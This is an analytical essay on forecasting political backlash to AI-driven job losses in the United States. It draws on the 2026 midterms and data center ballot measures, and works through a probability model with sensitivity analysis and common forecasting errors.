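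| Election | Change in unemployment over the term (points) | Actual share | Straight line | Kink at zero | Same share as before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | −3.0 | 51.1% | 55.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
| 2020 | +2.0 | 47.7% | 46.9% | 46.9% | 48.9% |
| 2024 | −2.5 | 49.2% | 54.8% | 52.3% | 52.3% |
| Average error | | | 3.4 points | 1.6 points | 1.7 points |

The kinked model's average error is half that of the straight line, almost entirely because it ignores good economic news. Its error is only a tenth of a point smaller than that of assuming no change, and guessing 50 percent beats all three, with an average error of 1.4 points. Only one of these elections followed a rise in unemployment, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about how voters respond to one. It also can't test the bend near 7 percent, because unemployment was below that level in all three Novembers.

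This comparison is unfair to serious forecasting models, which also include income, approval and time in office. But it suggests that a forecast of vote share based on unemployment alone is likely to miss by several points, whatever shape of relationship it assumes.

### Jobs and votes in November 2026

The midterm elections of November 3, 2026 tested a different part of Hall's forecast, that backlash would not come until unemployment had risen two points and there was a public story blaming AI. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which reproduces the official monthly figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, shows that unemployment fell from 4.5 percent in November 2025 to 4.0 percent in November 2026 and was never above 4.4 percent in between.

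These figures do not show a two-point rise from any recent starting point. The lowest unemployment rate of the past decade was 3.4 percent in April 2023, according to the Department of Labor, and the largest rise from that low was 1.1 points.

The job market is somewhat weaker than the falling unemployment rate suggests. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000 (Scripps News, *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). The share of adults who were working or looking for work fell from 62.5 to 61.8 percent over the year. Had it stayed at 62.5 with the same share of adults in jobs, unemployment would now be 5.1 percent. Retirement explains part of the fall, and even at 5.1 percent, unemployment would have risen by well under two points.

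Economists at Goldman Sachs also saw no wave of AI layoffs. Cameron (2026), in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*, reports that they expect little hiring or firing through 2027 and larger effects from AI in later years. Employers' announcements give more support to the public belief that AI is causing layoffs. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas found that employers cited AI for 121,401 job cuts announced through October, about 20 percent of the year's total. But that is less than 0.1 percent of the labor force, and some of those employers may have used AI as an excuse for cuts they wanted anyway.

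Neither of Hall's conditions had clearly been met, but the incumbent Republicans still lost heavily. Franzen (2026), in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*, reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans. At Hall's rate, the small fall in unemployment since Trump's election should have helped Republicans slightly.

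Many explanations for the Democrats' gains have nothing to do with AI. Garofalo (2026), in *The Data Center Revolt Foretold the Election Results*, lists high prices, the war in Iran and its effect on gasoline, and the usual midterm losses for the president's party, though he thinks few people expected a victory on this scale. Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*, reports that Democrats had gained a net 262 state legislative seats as of two days after the 2026 vote, and that they gained 308 in 2018, Trump's first midterm. Unemployment was 3.8 percent in 2018, and AI was not an issue.

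A post-election survey by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, also suggests that AI moved few votes directly. Cygnal's founder, Brent Buchanan, described the results at a *Newsweek* event, as reported in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026). AI ranked last among the reasons for people's votes, at 1 percent. Even if all those voters would otherwise have backed Republicans, AI moved the national vote by only one point. Yet when Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug makers.

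These answers are compatible, because someone can want a crackdown on AI companies and still vote on the price of groceries. A voter who blames a data center for a higher electricity bill might also choose the cost of living as the reason for their vote, so the 1 percent figure probably excludes some indirect effects.

### What the ballot measures decided

Voters could act more directly through local ballot measures on data centers. Some measures were rules proposed by residents' petitions, some were votes on decisions officials had made, and some were advisory. Bonatesta counts 41 contests, of which opponents of data centers won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centers and defeated 13 that would have helped them.

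| Type of measure | Contests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full ban | 5 | Approved |
| Partial ban, such as a ban on large sites only | 12 | Approved |
| Six-month moratorium | 3 | Approved |
| Zoning rules for areas that had none | 2 | Approved |
| Voter approval for large projects | 2 | Approved |
| Financial guarantees from developers who want tax breaks | 1 | Approved |
| Advisory vote against data centers | 2 | Approved |
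| Advisory vote in favor of data centers | 7 | Defeated |
| Change of land use to allow data centers | 5 | Defeated |
| Terms for a village's talks with a data center company | 1 | Defeated |
| Review of certain developments, including data centers | 1 | Defeated |

The review requirement, in Harwood, North Dakota, was the only contest that went the industry's way.

The measures vary widely in strength. Nine were only advisory. The moratoriums, all in Maine, last six months. Edgewater, Florida, wrote its ban into the city charter, which makes it harder to repeal than an ordinary ordinance. Several Ohio towns banned only sites that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly the electricity used by 20,000 homes. The rules apply only within town limits, so a developer can try the next town.

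Forty out of 41 also overstates the number of separate verdicts, because Ohio held 21 of the contests and four of those concerned plots of land in one town, Wilmington. Measures reach the ballot where people already oppose a project, so the places that voted were not a cross-section of the country. Still, opposition in Ohio went beyond those towns. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites an October poll by Bowling Green State University in which 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban on new data centers.

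Opponents of data centers had begun organizing long before the vote. Data Center Watch, a project that tracks these disputes, found that protesters blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, and that the number of active opposition groups more than doubled to 833 (Ars Technica, *$130 billion in data center projects blocked by protests*, 2026). The opponents came from both parties. In one survey, 53 percent of conservative Republicans opposed data centers in their area, compared with 44 percent of moderate Republicans (Spotlight PA, 2026).

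### Backlash to AI, or to building

One reading is that people mobilized against AI without the trigger Hall predicted. A ban is a concrete, punitive demand, as Hall's definition of backlash requires. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) describes the land disputes as a proxy for wider anxiety about AI's effect on jobs and daily life. At the *Newsweek* event, the Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said that AI executives' own warnings about job losses had added to that anxiety. Buchanan had heard focus group participants call data centers "soulless" buildings where "nobody actually works".

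Voters may instead have been opposing construction near their homes. Yglesias (2026), in *I'm not convinced the "A.I. backlash" is real*, argued in February that data center skeptics worried about local effects, not AI. Thompson (2026), in *AI on the Ballot*, also treats the November results as a sign of American opposition to building. The measures fit this view, since they set limits on land, power and water, and none that Bonatesta describes concerns jobs. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, ties the results to utility costs, pollution and a years-long campaign by Black environmental organizers.

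The ballot results are only weak evidence for one reading over the other, because they were likely under both. Suppose a forecaster thinks the two readings are equally likely, and that a sweep like this one had an 80 percent chance if people were angry about AI and a 70 percent chance if they only disliked the buildings. The sweep then raises the probability of the first reading from 50 to 53 percent. A vote on taxing companies that replace workers would be much more informative, because disliking a building gives nobody a reason to support such a tax. A vote on an equally large warehouse would also be much more informative, because the warehouse should do as badly as a data center if people object to the construction.

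The local reading explains the content of the measures better, and Hall had already adopted it in May, citing Yglesias, so it isn't an after-the-fact excuse. That leaves his forecast about job losses untested. But the local reading doesn't explain why Cygnal's respondents wanted a crackdown on AI companies as well as data centers. Some hostility to the industry clearly exists without job losses, and Hall's claim that Americans were anxious but not yet making demands looks weaker than it did in May.

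### Scoring the five events

The cut-offs below were proposed for the rewritten version of Hall's forecast. Their deadlines are in late 2028, so the table shows their status in early December 2026.

| Event | On the original cut-off | If opposition to data centers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | Not met: 1 percent named advancing technology in Gallup's September poll, against a cut-off of 10 | Not met: AI was the main reason for 1 percent of votes |
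| Vote swing | No score until the 2028 presidential election | A large swing in the midterms, mostly for other reasons |
| Mobilization | Not met by these contests: all 41 were local and concerned data centers | Met |
| Bills introduced | No score yet: a new Congress restarts the count of cosponsors in January | Candidates promised moratoriums |
| Sharp policy shift | Not met: no federal law of the required kind | Met in some towns, not nationally |

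The definition matters most for mobilization. A forecaster who trusted Hall's threshold might have given mobilization a 5 percent chance while unemployment stayed low. If only measures about jobs count, that forecast's Brier score is 0.0025, which is nearly perfect. If data centers count too, it is 0.90, which is close to the worst possible. A forecaster with no threshold in mind who said 30 percent would score 0.09 under the first definition and 0.49 under the second. The forecaster who trusted the threshold therefore does better only if data centers are excluded.

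People can mobilize around an issue before most voters consider it important, because a few committed people can put a measure on a local ballot and their neighbors only have to vote for it. Forecasters should therefore track petitions and local groups separately from national polls.

### Policy after the vote

In the first month after the election, the most definite policy changes were the local measures. Voters in Clarksville, Arkansas, and Mandan, North Dakota, were due to decide three more in December. Larger changes depend on officials who take office in January. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Democrats won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia on promises to pause or slow data center construction, and those states account for more than 40 percent of planned American capacity.

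Incumbents had started to change policy before they lost. In August, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas paused permits for new data centers until regulators had studied their effects (Waldman, 2026, *Big tech has itself to blame for the data center backlash*). Abbott, who had promoted the industry for years, still lost. Fear of a backlash had changed state policy three months before the election, and a forecaster who waited for the results would have missed the change.

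Federal policy is harder to move. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, in Jacobin's *An Effective AI Pushback Has to Go Beyond the Local* (2026), considers federal action blocked for now and looks to states and towns. Franzen sees no single Democratic mandate on AI, though the new majorities can investigate, bargain over spending and block nominees. Some winners campaigned on changes their new office can't make. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot — and They Lost Everywhere*, notes that James Talarico, the senator-elect from Texas, called for ending the state's sales-tax exemption for data centers, which only the state legislature can repeal.

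None of these steps helps people who lose work to AI. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said at the *Newsweek* event that he didn't think there was a robust set of policy answers to workers' fears yet. He mentioned training and rules on AI layoffs, but admitted the rules would be hard to enforce.

Limits on data centers could also make Hall's conditions less likely to be met. Cameron describes an analysis for the Peterson Institute for International Economics by Era Dabla-Norris and Anton Korinek, who contrast a runaway scenario of widespread job losses with one in which regulation and public skepticism slow the adoption of AI and keep its effects on work manageable. If the new governors do slow construction, a forecaster should lower the estimated chance of a two-point rise in unemployment only slightly, because companies can build elsewhere and the models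 they already run can replace workers without new data centers.

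## A worked forecast for the United States to the end of 2028

Hall gave no probability for his forecast, but a forecaster can build one from five smaller estimates. The event to forecast is a sharp policy shift on AI and jobs by December 31, 2028. As before, that means either a federal law containing one of the punitive demands on Hall's list, or at least $50 billion in new spending in one year on workers displaced by AI. Relief for the unemployed counts only if Congress names AI as a reason for it. A presidential order doesn't count and needs a separate forecast.

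- u is the chance that unemployment rises by two points, so that its three-month average reaches 6.1 percent before the end of 2028.
- a is the chance that the public mainly blames AI, if unemployment does rise that much.
- w1 is the chance of the policy shift after a rise that the public blames on AI.
- w2 is the chance of the policy shift after a rise that the public blames on something else.
- w3 is the chance of the policy shift without any such rise.

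The forecast is

P = u·a·w1 + u·(1 − a)·w2 + (1 − u)·w3.

Here is the calculation with purely illustrative inputs: u = 0.25, a = 0.6, w1 = 0.5, w2 = 0.2 and w3 = 0.1.

| Route | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Rise blamed on AI | 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.5 | 0.075 |
| Rise blamed on something else | 0.25 × 0.4 × 0.2 | 0.020 |
| No two-point rise | 0.75 × 0.1 | 0.075 |
| Total | | 0.170 |

The forecast is 17 percent. The route with no rise contributes as much as the route Hall describes, because it is five times as likely (0.75 against 0.15) and a law is one-fifth as likely on it. Doubling u to 0.5 raises the forecast only to 24 percent, because the contribution of the no-rise route falls to 0.05.

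### The chance of a two-point rise

Unemployment has risen by two percentage points or more 12 times since 1948, or about once every 6.6 years. If such rises come at random, the chance of at least one in the 25 months to December 2028 is 1 − e^(−2.08/6.6), or 27 percent. Only four of the 12 came after 1984, and at the rate since then, the chance is 18 percent.

These figures assume that AI changes nothing. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports forecasts that allow for its effects, which 69 economists gave between October 2025 and February 2026. Their median forecast for unemployment in 2030 was about 5 percent, as Hall notes in Free Systems. If AI progress is rapid, meaning that AI outperforms all humans at many tasks and runs businesses as well as a competent chief executive, the median is 6 percent. On average, the economists put the chance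 of that scenario by 2030 at 14 percent. AI has advanced quickly since the survey closed, so they might give it a higher probability now.

A median forecast doesn't show how likely the extremes are. If the errors in a 5 percent forecast follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the chance of 6.1 percent or more is Φ((5.0 − 6.1) / 1.5), or 23 percent. With a standard deviation of 2 points, it is 29 percent. The forecast is for a date more than a year after the end of 2028, which biases these figures upward. They also cover only that date and not the months before it, which biases them downward.

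Economists at Goldman Sachs expect unemployment to rise by only about half a point while workers adjust to AI, according to Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs*. Their outlook for 2027 is calm, but Cameron reports that they warn the full effect of AI on jobs may stay hidden until a recession. Employment in routine occupations fell sharply in past recessions, especially after productivity booms, and did not recover.

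The median forecast on the forecasting platform Metaculus is that employment will be 0.5 percent lower in 2030 than in 2025, and 4 percent lower in 2035. If the labor force stayed at its 2025 size, the 2030 decline would add about half a percentage point to the unemployment rate.

Traders on Kalshi, an exchange where people bet on future events, were far gloomier in June 2026. Traders Union's *Kalshi traders price higher U.S. unemployment risk* reports that they put the chance of unemployment passing 8 percent before 2030 at 60 percent, and 9 percent at 47 percent. If the risk is the same every year, the first figure implies a 42 percent chance of passing 8 percent by the end of 2028, so the chance of passing 6.1 percent must be higher. Unemployment has passed 9 percent in only three slumps since 1948. At that rate, the chance of it happening in three and a half years is about 12 percent,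 so the traders must expect either an AI shock or a very unusual recession. The prices of bets that take years to pay out are a noisy guide, because few people want to tie up money for that long to correct them.

The highest forecast comes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who warned in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years. If unemployment rose steadily from 4.0 percent now to 10 percent in mid-2030, it would pass 6.1 percent in early 2028.

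*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Anthropic Institute, calculates what would have to be true for unemployment to rise that far. In its model, AI takes over tasks in management, professional, sales and office work, and displaced workers look for jobs in other occupations. The table shows three scenarios for the start of 2030.

| Scenario | Share of all tasks AI affects | Share of AI use that replaces the worker | Unemployment |
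|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 50% | 3.9% |
| Substantial | 12% | 75% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | 30% | 90% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, AI creates no new tasks for people, displaced workers find it much harder than in the past to change occupations, and economic output grows by 15 percent a year. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios, and nearly all of the difference between them appears after 2027. They also surveyed Americans about AI and fed each person's answers into the model. The median result was 4.6 percent unemployment, but for a quarter of the respondents who answered every question, the result was about 6 percent or more. The model leaves out recessions, so a forecaster has to add that risk separately.

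### Why the forecasts disagree

The forecasts disagree less than they seem to, because they measure different things. The economists' 5 percent is a median, Amodei's range is a warning about what could happen, and Goldman's half a point is the effect of AI alone, so a forecaster could accept all three.

Hall reports from the economists' survey that the rest is mostly about what AI will do to the economy, not how fast AI will improve. Economists who expect slow effects pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity, and that businesses need time to adopt new tools.

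The forecasts also differ in whether displaced workers keep looking for work. In the economists' rapid scenario, unemployment is 6 percent in 2030, but the share of adults who work or look for work falls to 59.1 percent. That leaves 55.6 percent of adults with a job, compared with 59.3 percent in November 2026. If participation stayed at its current 61.8 percent, the same number of jobs would mean 10 percent unemployment, the bottom of Amodei's range. Retirement explains part of the fall in participation, so the 10 percent figure overstates the effect of displaced workers who stop looking. Still, two forecasters could expect similar job losses but unemployment rates several points apart.

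| Source | Forecast | Chance of reaching 6.1 percent by the end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Past rises since 1948 | One every 6.6 years | 27% |
| Past rises since 1985 | One every 10.5 years | 18% |
| Forecasting Research Institute | Median of 5 percent in 2030 | 23 to 29%, depending on the assumed error |
| Goldman Sachs | Half a point from AI, little of it before 2028 | Low, but not stated |
| Metaculus | 0.5 percent fewer jobs in 2030 than in 2025 | Low, but not stated |
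| Korinek and colleagues | 3.9, 4.6 or 11.9 percent in 2030 | None, because the scenarios have no probabilities |
| Kalshi traders, June 2026 | 60 percent chance of passing 8 percent before 2030 | Above 42% |
| Amodei | 10 to 20 percent within five years | High, if the warning comes true at a steady pace |

The average of the long-run rate and the lower estimate from the economists' survey is 25 percent, which happens to equal the illustrative figure. A reasonable range is 15 to 45 percent. The low end suits a reader who trusts Goldman's calm outlook for 2027, and the high end suits one who trusts the traders.

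### The other four inputs

The illustrative value of 0.6 for a looks too high. Many people already expect AI to destroy jobs, but the test requires at least half of adults to name AI as the main reason for the rise, and voters have tended to blame other things for job losses from past automation. Through October, employers attributed slightly more job cuts to economic conditions than to AI. If Goldman's economists are right that AI job losses will surface in a recession, the public could blame the recession as well. An estimate of 0.4, with a range from 0.2 to 0.7, seems fair, but it is a judgment.

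The estimate of w1 starts from the past record, in which a major law accompanied 11 of 12 rises, or about 0.9. Perhaps 0.6 of such laws would meet the $50 billion minimum, and perhaps 0.8 would pass in time, since a rise in late 2028 would leave Congress only weeks. If the public blames AI, Congress might name AI in the law 0.7 of the time. The product of these four numbers is 0.30. Punitive laws followed about one rise in 12, and allowing for them lifts w1 to roughly 0.35. The range might run from 0.15, if the president vetoes most of what Congress sends him, to 0.6, if Congress reacts as fast as it did in 2020.

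For w2, the only input that changes much is the chance that Congress names AI in a law when the public blames something else. If that chance is 0.1, the same product falls to 0.04. Allowing for a punitive law raises w2 to about 0.05, with a range from 0.02 to 0.2.

The economists' survey is a rough guide to w3. One of its proposals would give displaced workers up to $25,000 a year in training credits, and would cost $50 billion a year if two million people took the full amount. Nearly 72 percent of the economists supported it, but they put its chance of becoming law by the end of 2026 at 10 percent. A large policy change that happens once every 20 years on average also has about a 10 percent chance of happening in any two-year period. Both figures are probably too high for a law that Donald Trump could veto, so 0.05 is a better estimate, with a range from 0.02 to 0.10.

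With these inputs, the forecast is

0.25 × 0.4 × 0.35 + 0.25 × 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.035 + 0.0075 + 0.0375 = 0.08.

The chance of a sharp federal policy shift by the end of 2028 is therefore about 8 percent, less than half the illustrative figure. The no-rise route still contributes slightly more to it than the blamed-rise route.

### Which input matters most

The table changes one input at a time and holds the others at their central values.

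| Input | Low | Central | High | Forecast at the low value | Forecast at the high value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u, two-point rise | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 6.8% | 10.4% |
| a, public blames AI | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 6.5% | 10.3% |
| w1, law after a blamed rise | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.6 | 6.0% | 10.5% |
| w2, law after an unblamed rise | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 7.6% | 10.3% |
| w3, law without a rise | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 5.8% | 11.8% |

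The chance of a law without a rise in unemployment, w3, affects the forecast most, even though its range is the narrowest. It applies to three-quarters of the possible futures, so each extra percentage point of w3 adds 0.75 points to the forecast. An extra point of w1 adds only 0.1, because a rise blamed on AI has a one in ten chance of happening. Estimating w3 therefore deserves much of the time a forecaster might otherwise spend refining an unemployment estimate.

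The forecast is 2 percent if all five inputs are at their low ends and 27 percent if all are at their high ends. Either combination is unlikely unless one cause, such as very fast AI progress, pushes every input in the same direction.

The definition of the event affects the forecast even more than w3 does. If any relief law of $50 billion or more counts after a two-point rise, even one that doesn't mention AI, the last factor in the calculation of w1 and w2 drops out, and both become at least 0.43. This change in definition alone raises the forecast to 15 percent.

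### An uncertain threshold

In the formula, the chance of a law jumps at the two-point threshold from 5 percent to 17 percent (0.4 × 0.35 + 0.6 × 0.05). There is no evidence that the jump comes at exactly two points, so a forecaster should also try thresholds of one and three.

Unemployment has risen by at least one percentage point 13 times since 1948, most recently in a rise that stopped at 1.1 points in November 2025. Seven of the 13 rises reached three points. The second column below shows chances for the next 25 months calculated from these counts, and the third uses the economists' median of 5 percent with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

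| Threshold | Past rises | Economists' median | Average, used as u | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point (5.1 percent) | 29% | 47% | 38% | 9.6% |
| 2 points (6.1 percent) | 27% | 23% | 25% | 8.0% |
| 3 points (7.1 percent) | 17% | 8% | 12% | 6.4% |

If the three thresholds are equally likely, the forecast averages 8.0 percent, the same as with the two-point threshold alone. Not knowing the threshold therefore makes almost no difference to a forecast made today.

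The threshold matters more once unemployment starts to rise. Suppose the three-month average reaches 5.1 percent. If the threshold is one point, unemployment has passed it and the forecast is 17 percent. Of the 13 past one-point rises, 12 went on to two points and seven to three, which gives forecasts of 16 percent for a two-point threshold and 11 percent for a three-point threshold. The three forecasts average about 15 percent, nearly double the starting figure. If unemployment then reaches 6.1 percent, the average rises by only another half a point. Most of the change in the forecast would therefore come a full point before unemployment reached Hall's two-point mark.

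That result depends on how past rises in unemployment behaved. All 12 that reached two percentage points came in or around recessions, which tend to gather speed. A rise caused by slow hiring could stop at one percentage point, as the latest one did.

### Revising the forecast

New evidence usually changes one or two inputs. A forecaster can revise an input by converting it to odds and multiplying by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the event is coming than if it is not.

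The Bureau of Labor Statistics will publish the December 2026 jobs report on January 8, 2027, and Money Tracker Daily lists 11 more reports through December 3. Suppose one of them shows unemployment rising by 0.4 points in a month. If an increase that large is three times as common before a two-point rise as at other times, a ratio anyone can estimate from the monthly series, the odds of a two-point rise go from 1:3 to 1:1, which puts u at 0.5 and the forecast at 11 percent.

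Most reports justify a much smaller change in u, and after November's a forecaster might reasonably leave it where it was. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) explains why that report was hard to interpret. Employers cut jobs and the Bureau lowered its earlier count for September and October by 78,000, yet the unemployment rate fell because about 178,000 people left the labor force. One economist called the report "awesomely strong", while others were alarmed. Economists still expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, according to Global News' *U.S. saw surprise November job losses as economists still expect rate hike* (2026), and higher rates make a recession somewhat more likely.

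Each month that passes without a two-point rise also lowers the chance of one by the end of 2028. At the historical rate, that chance falls from 27 percent with 25 months left to 15 percent with 13 left, or by about one percentage point a month. Similarly, Kalshi traders put the odds of a recession in 2026 at 16 percent in June, and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kalshi's recession odds hit a record low near 0% for 2026* (2026) reports that they were close to zero by November 8, when little of the year was left.

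A poll about blame changes a, the probability that the public would blame AI for a rise in unemployment. Suppose 30 percent of adults name AI as the main threat to jobs, and that this result is twice as likely if the public would blame AI for a rise. Then a goes from 0.4 to 0.57. While unemployment is low, this raises the forecast by only 1.3 points, to 9.3 percent. After a two-point rise in unemployment, the same change in a would raise the forecast from 17 to 22 percent. Polls about blame therefore move the forecast about four times as much once the rise has happened, so the expensive ones can wait until then.

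A large layoff blamed on AI affects the forecast mostly through politics. If a company cuts 30,000 jobs and none of the workers find another, national unemployment rises by less than 0.02 points, so u should barely move. A two-point rise takes about 3.4 million more unemployed people, or about 115 such layoffs. The news might raise a from 0.4 to 0.45. It might also persuade a few members of Congress to support a bill immediately, which would raise w3 from 0.05 to 0.06. With both changes, the forecast becomes 9.1 percent, and about two-thirds of the increase comes from w3.

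| News | Input revised | Forecast before | Forecast after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment leaps by 0.4 points in a month | u from 0.25 to 0.5 | 8.0% | 11.0% |
| Poll shows blame for AI, unemployment still low | a from 0.4 to 0.57 | 8.0% | 9.3% |
| The same poll after a two-point rise | a from 0.4 to 0.57 | 17.0% | 22.1% |
| A company blames AI for 30,000 layoffs | a from 0.4 to 0.45, w3 from 0.05 to 0.06 | 8.0% | 9.1% |

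### Common errors

The easiest mistake is to count the same evidence twice. A big layoff appears in the company's announcement, then in the monthly count of announced job cuts, then in the jobs report, and perhaps in a poll taken the week after. A forecaster who revises after each one counts a single event four times. Published forecasts also share evidence. Kalshi's traders have read Goldman's reports and heard Amodei's warnings, so agreement between a market and an expert is weaker confirmation than it looks. In the formula, raising both u and w1 because AI might cause a recession is also double-counting.

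Another mistake is to use the probability of a different event. EconoTimes' *U.S. Households Put 45.3% Odds on Rising Unemployment, Highest Since April 2020* (2026) reports the average chance that households in a New York Fed survey give to unemployment being higher a year from now. That figure can't serve as u, because a rise of a tenth of a point would count. Kalshi reported in March that traders saw a 30 percent chance of an AI-driven economic crisis before July 2028. That bet pays out if any three of five things happen, and unemployment above 10 percent is only one of them. It could pay out with unemployment at 4 percent if the stock market crashed, house prices fell in one large city and consumer prices fell for a month.

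People also come to treat illustrative numbers as findings. Hall called two points arbitrary, so the 6.1 percent cut-off is arbitrary too, and nobody has found that American politics changes at that level of unemployment. A forecaster who keeps repeating the number may start to treat 6.0 percent as safe and 6.2 percent as a crisis. Recalculating with other cut-offs, as in the table of thresholds, is a quick way to guard against this.

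The worst mistake in this forecast would be to leave out the routes to policy change that need no job losses. Setting w3 to zero cuts the forecast from 8.0 to 4.3 percent. It also ignores news that can change w3 while unemployment stays low, such as hearings in the new Congress, the number of Republican cosponsors on an AI bill, or a candidate who wins in the 2028 primaries by running against AI companies. The votes against data centers in November 2026 came while unemployment was falling, so a forecaster who watched only the jobs reports would have had no warning of them.
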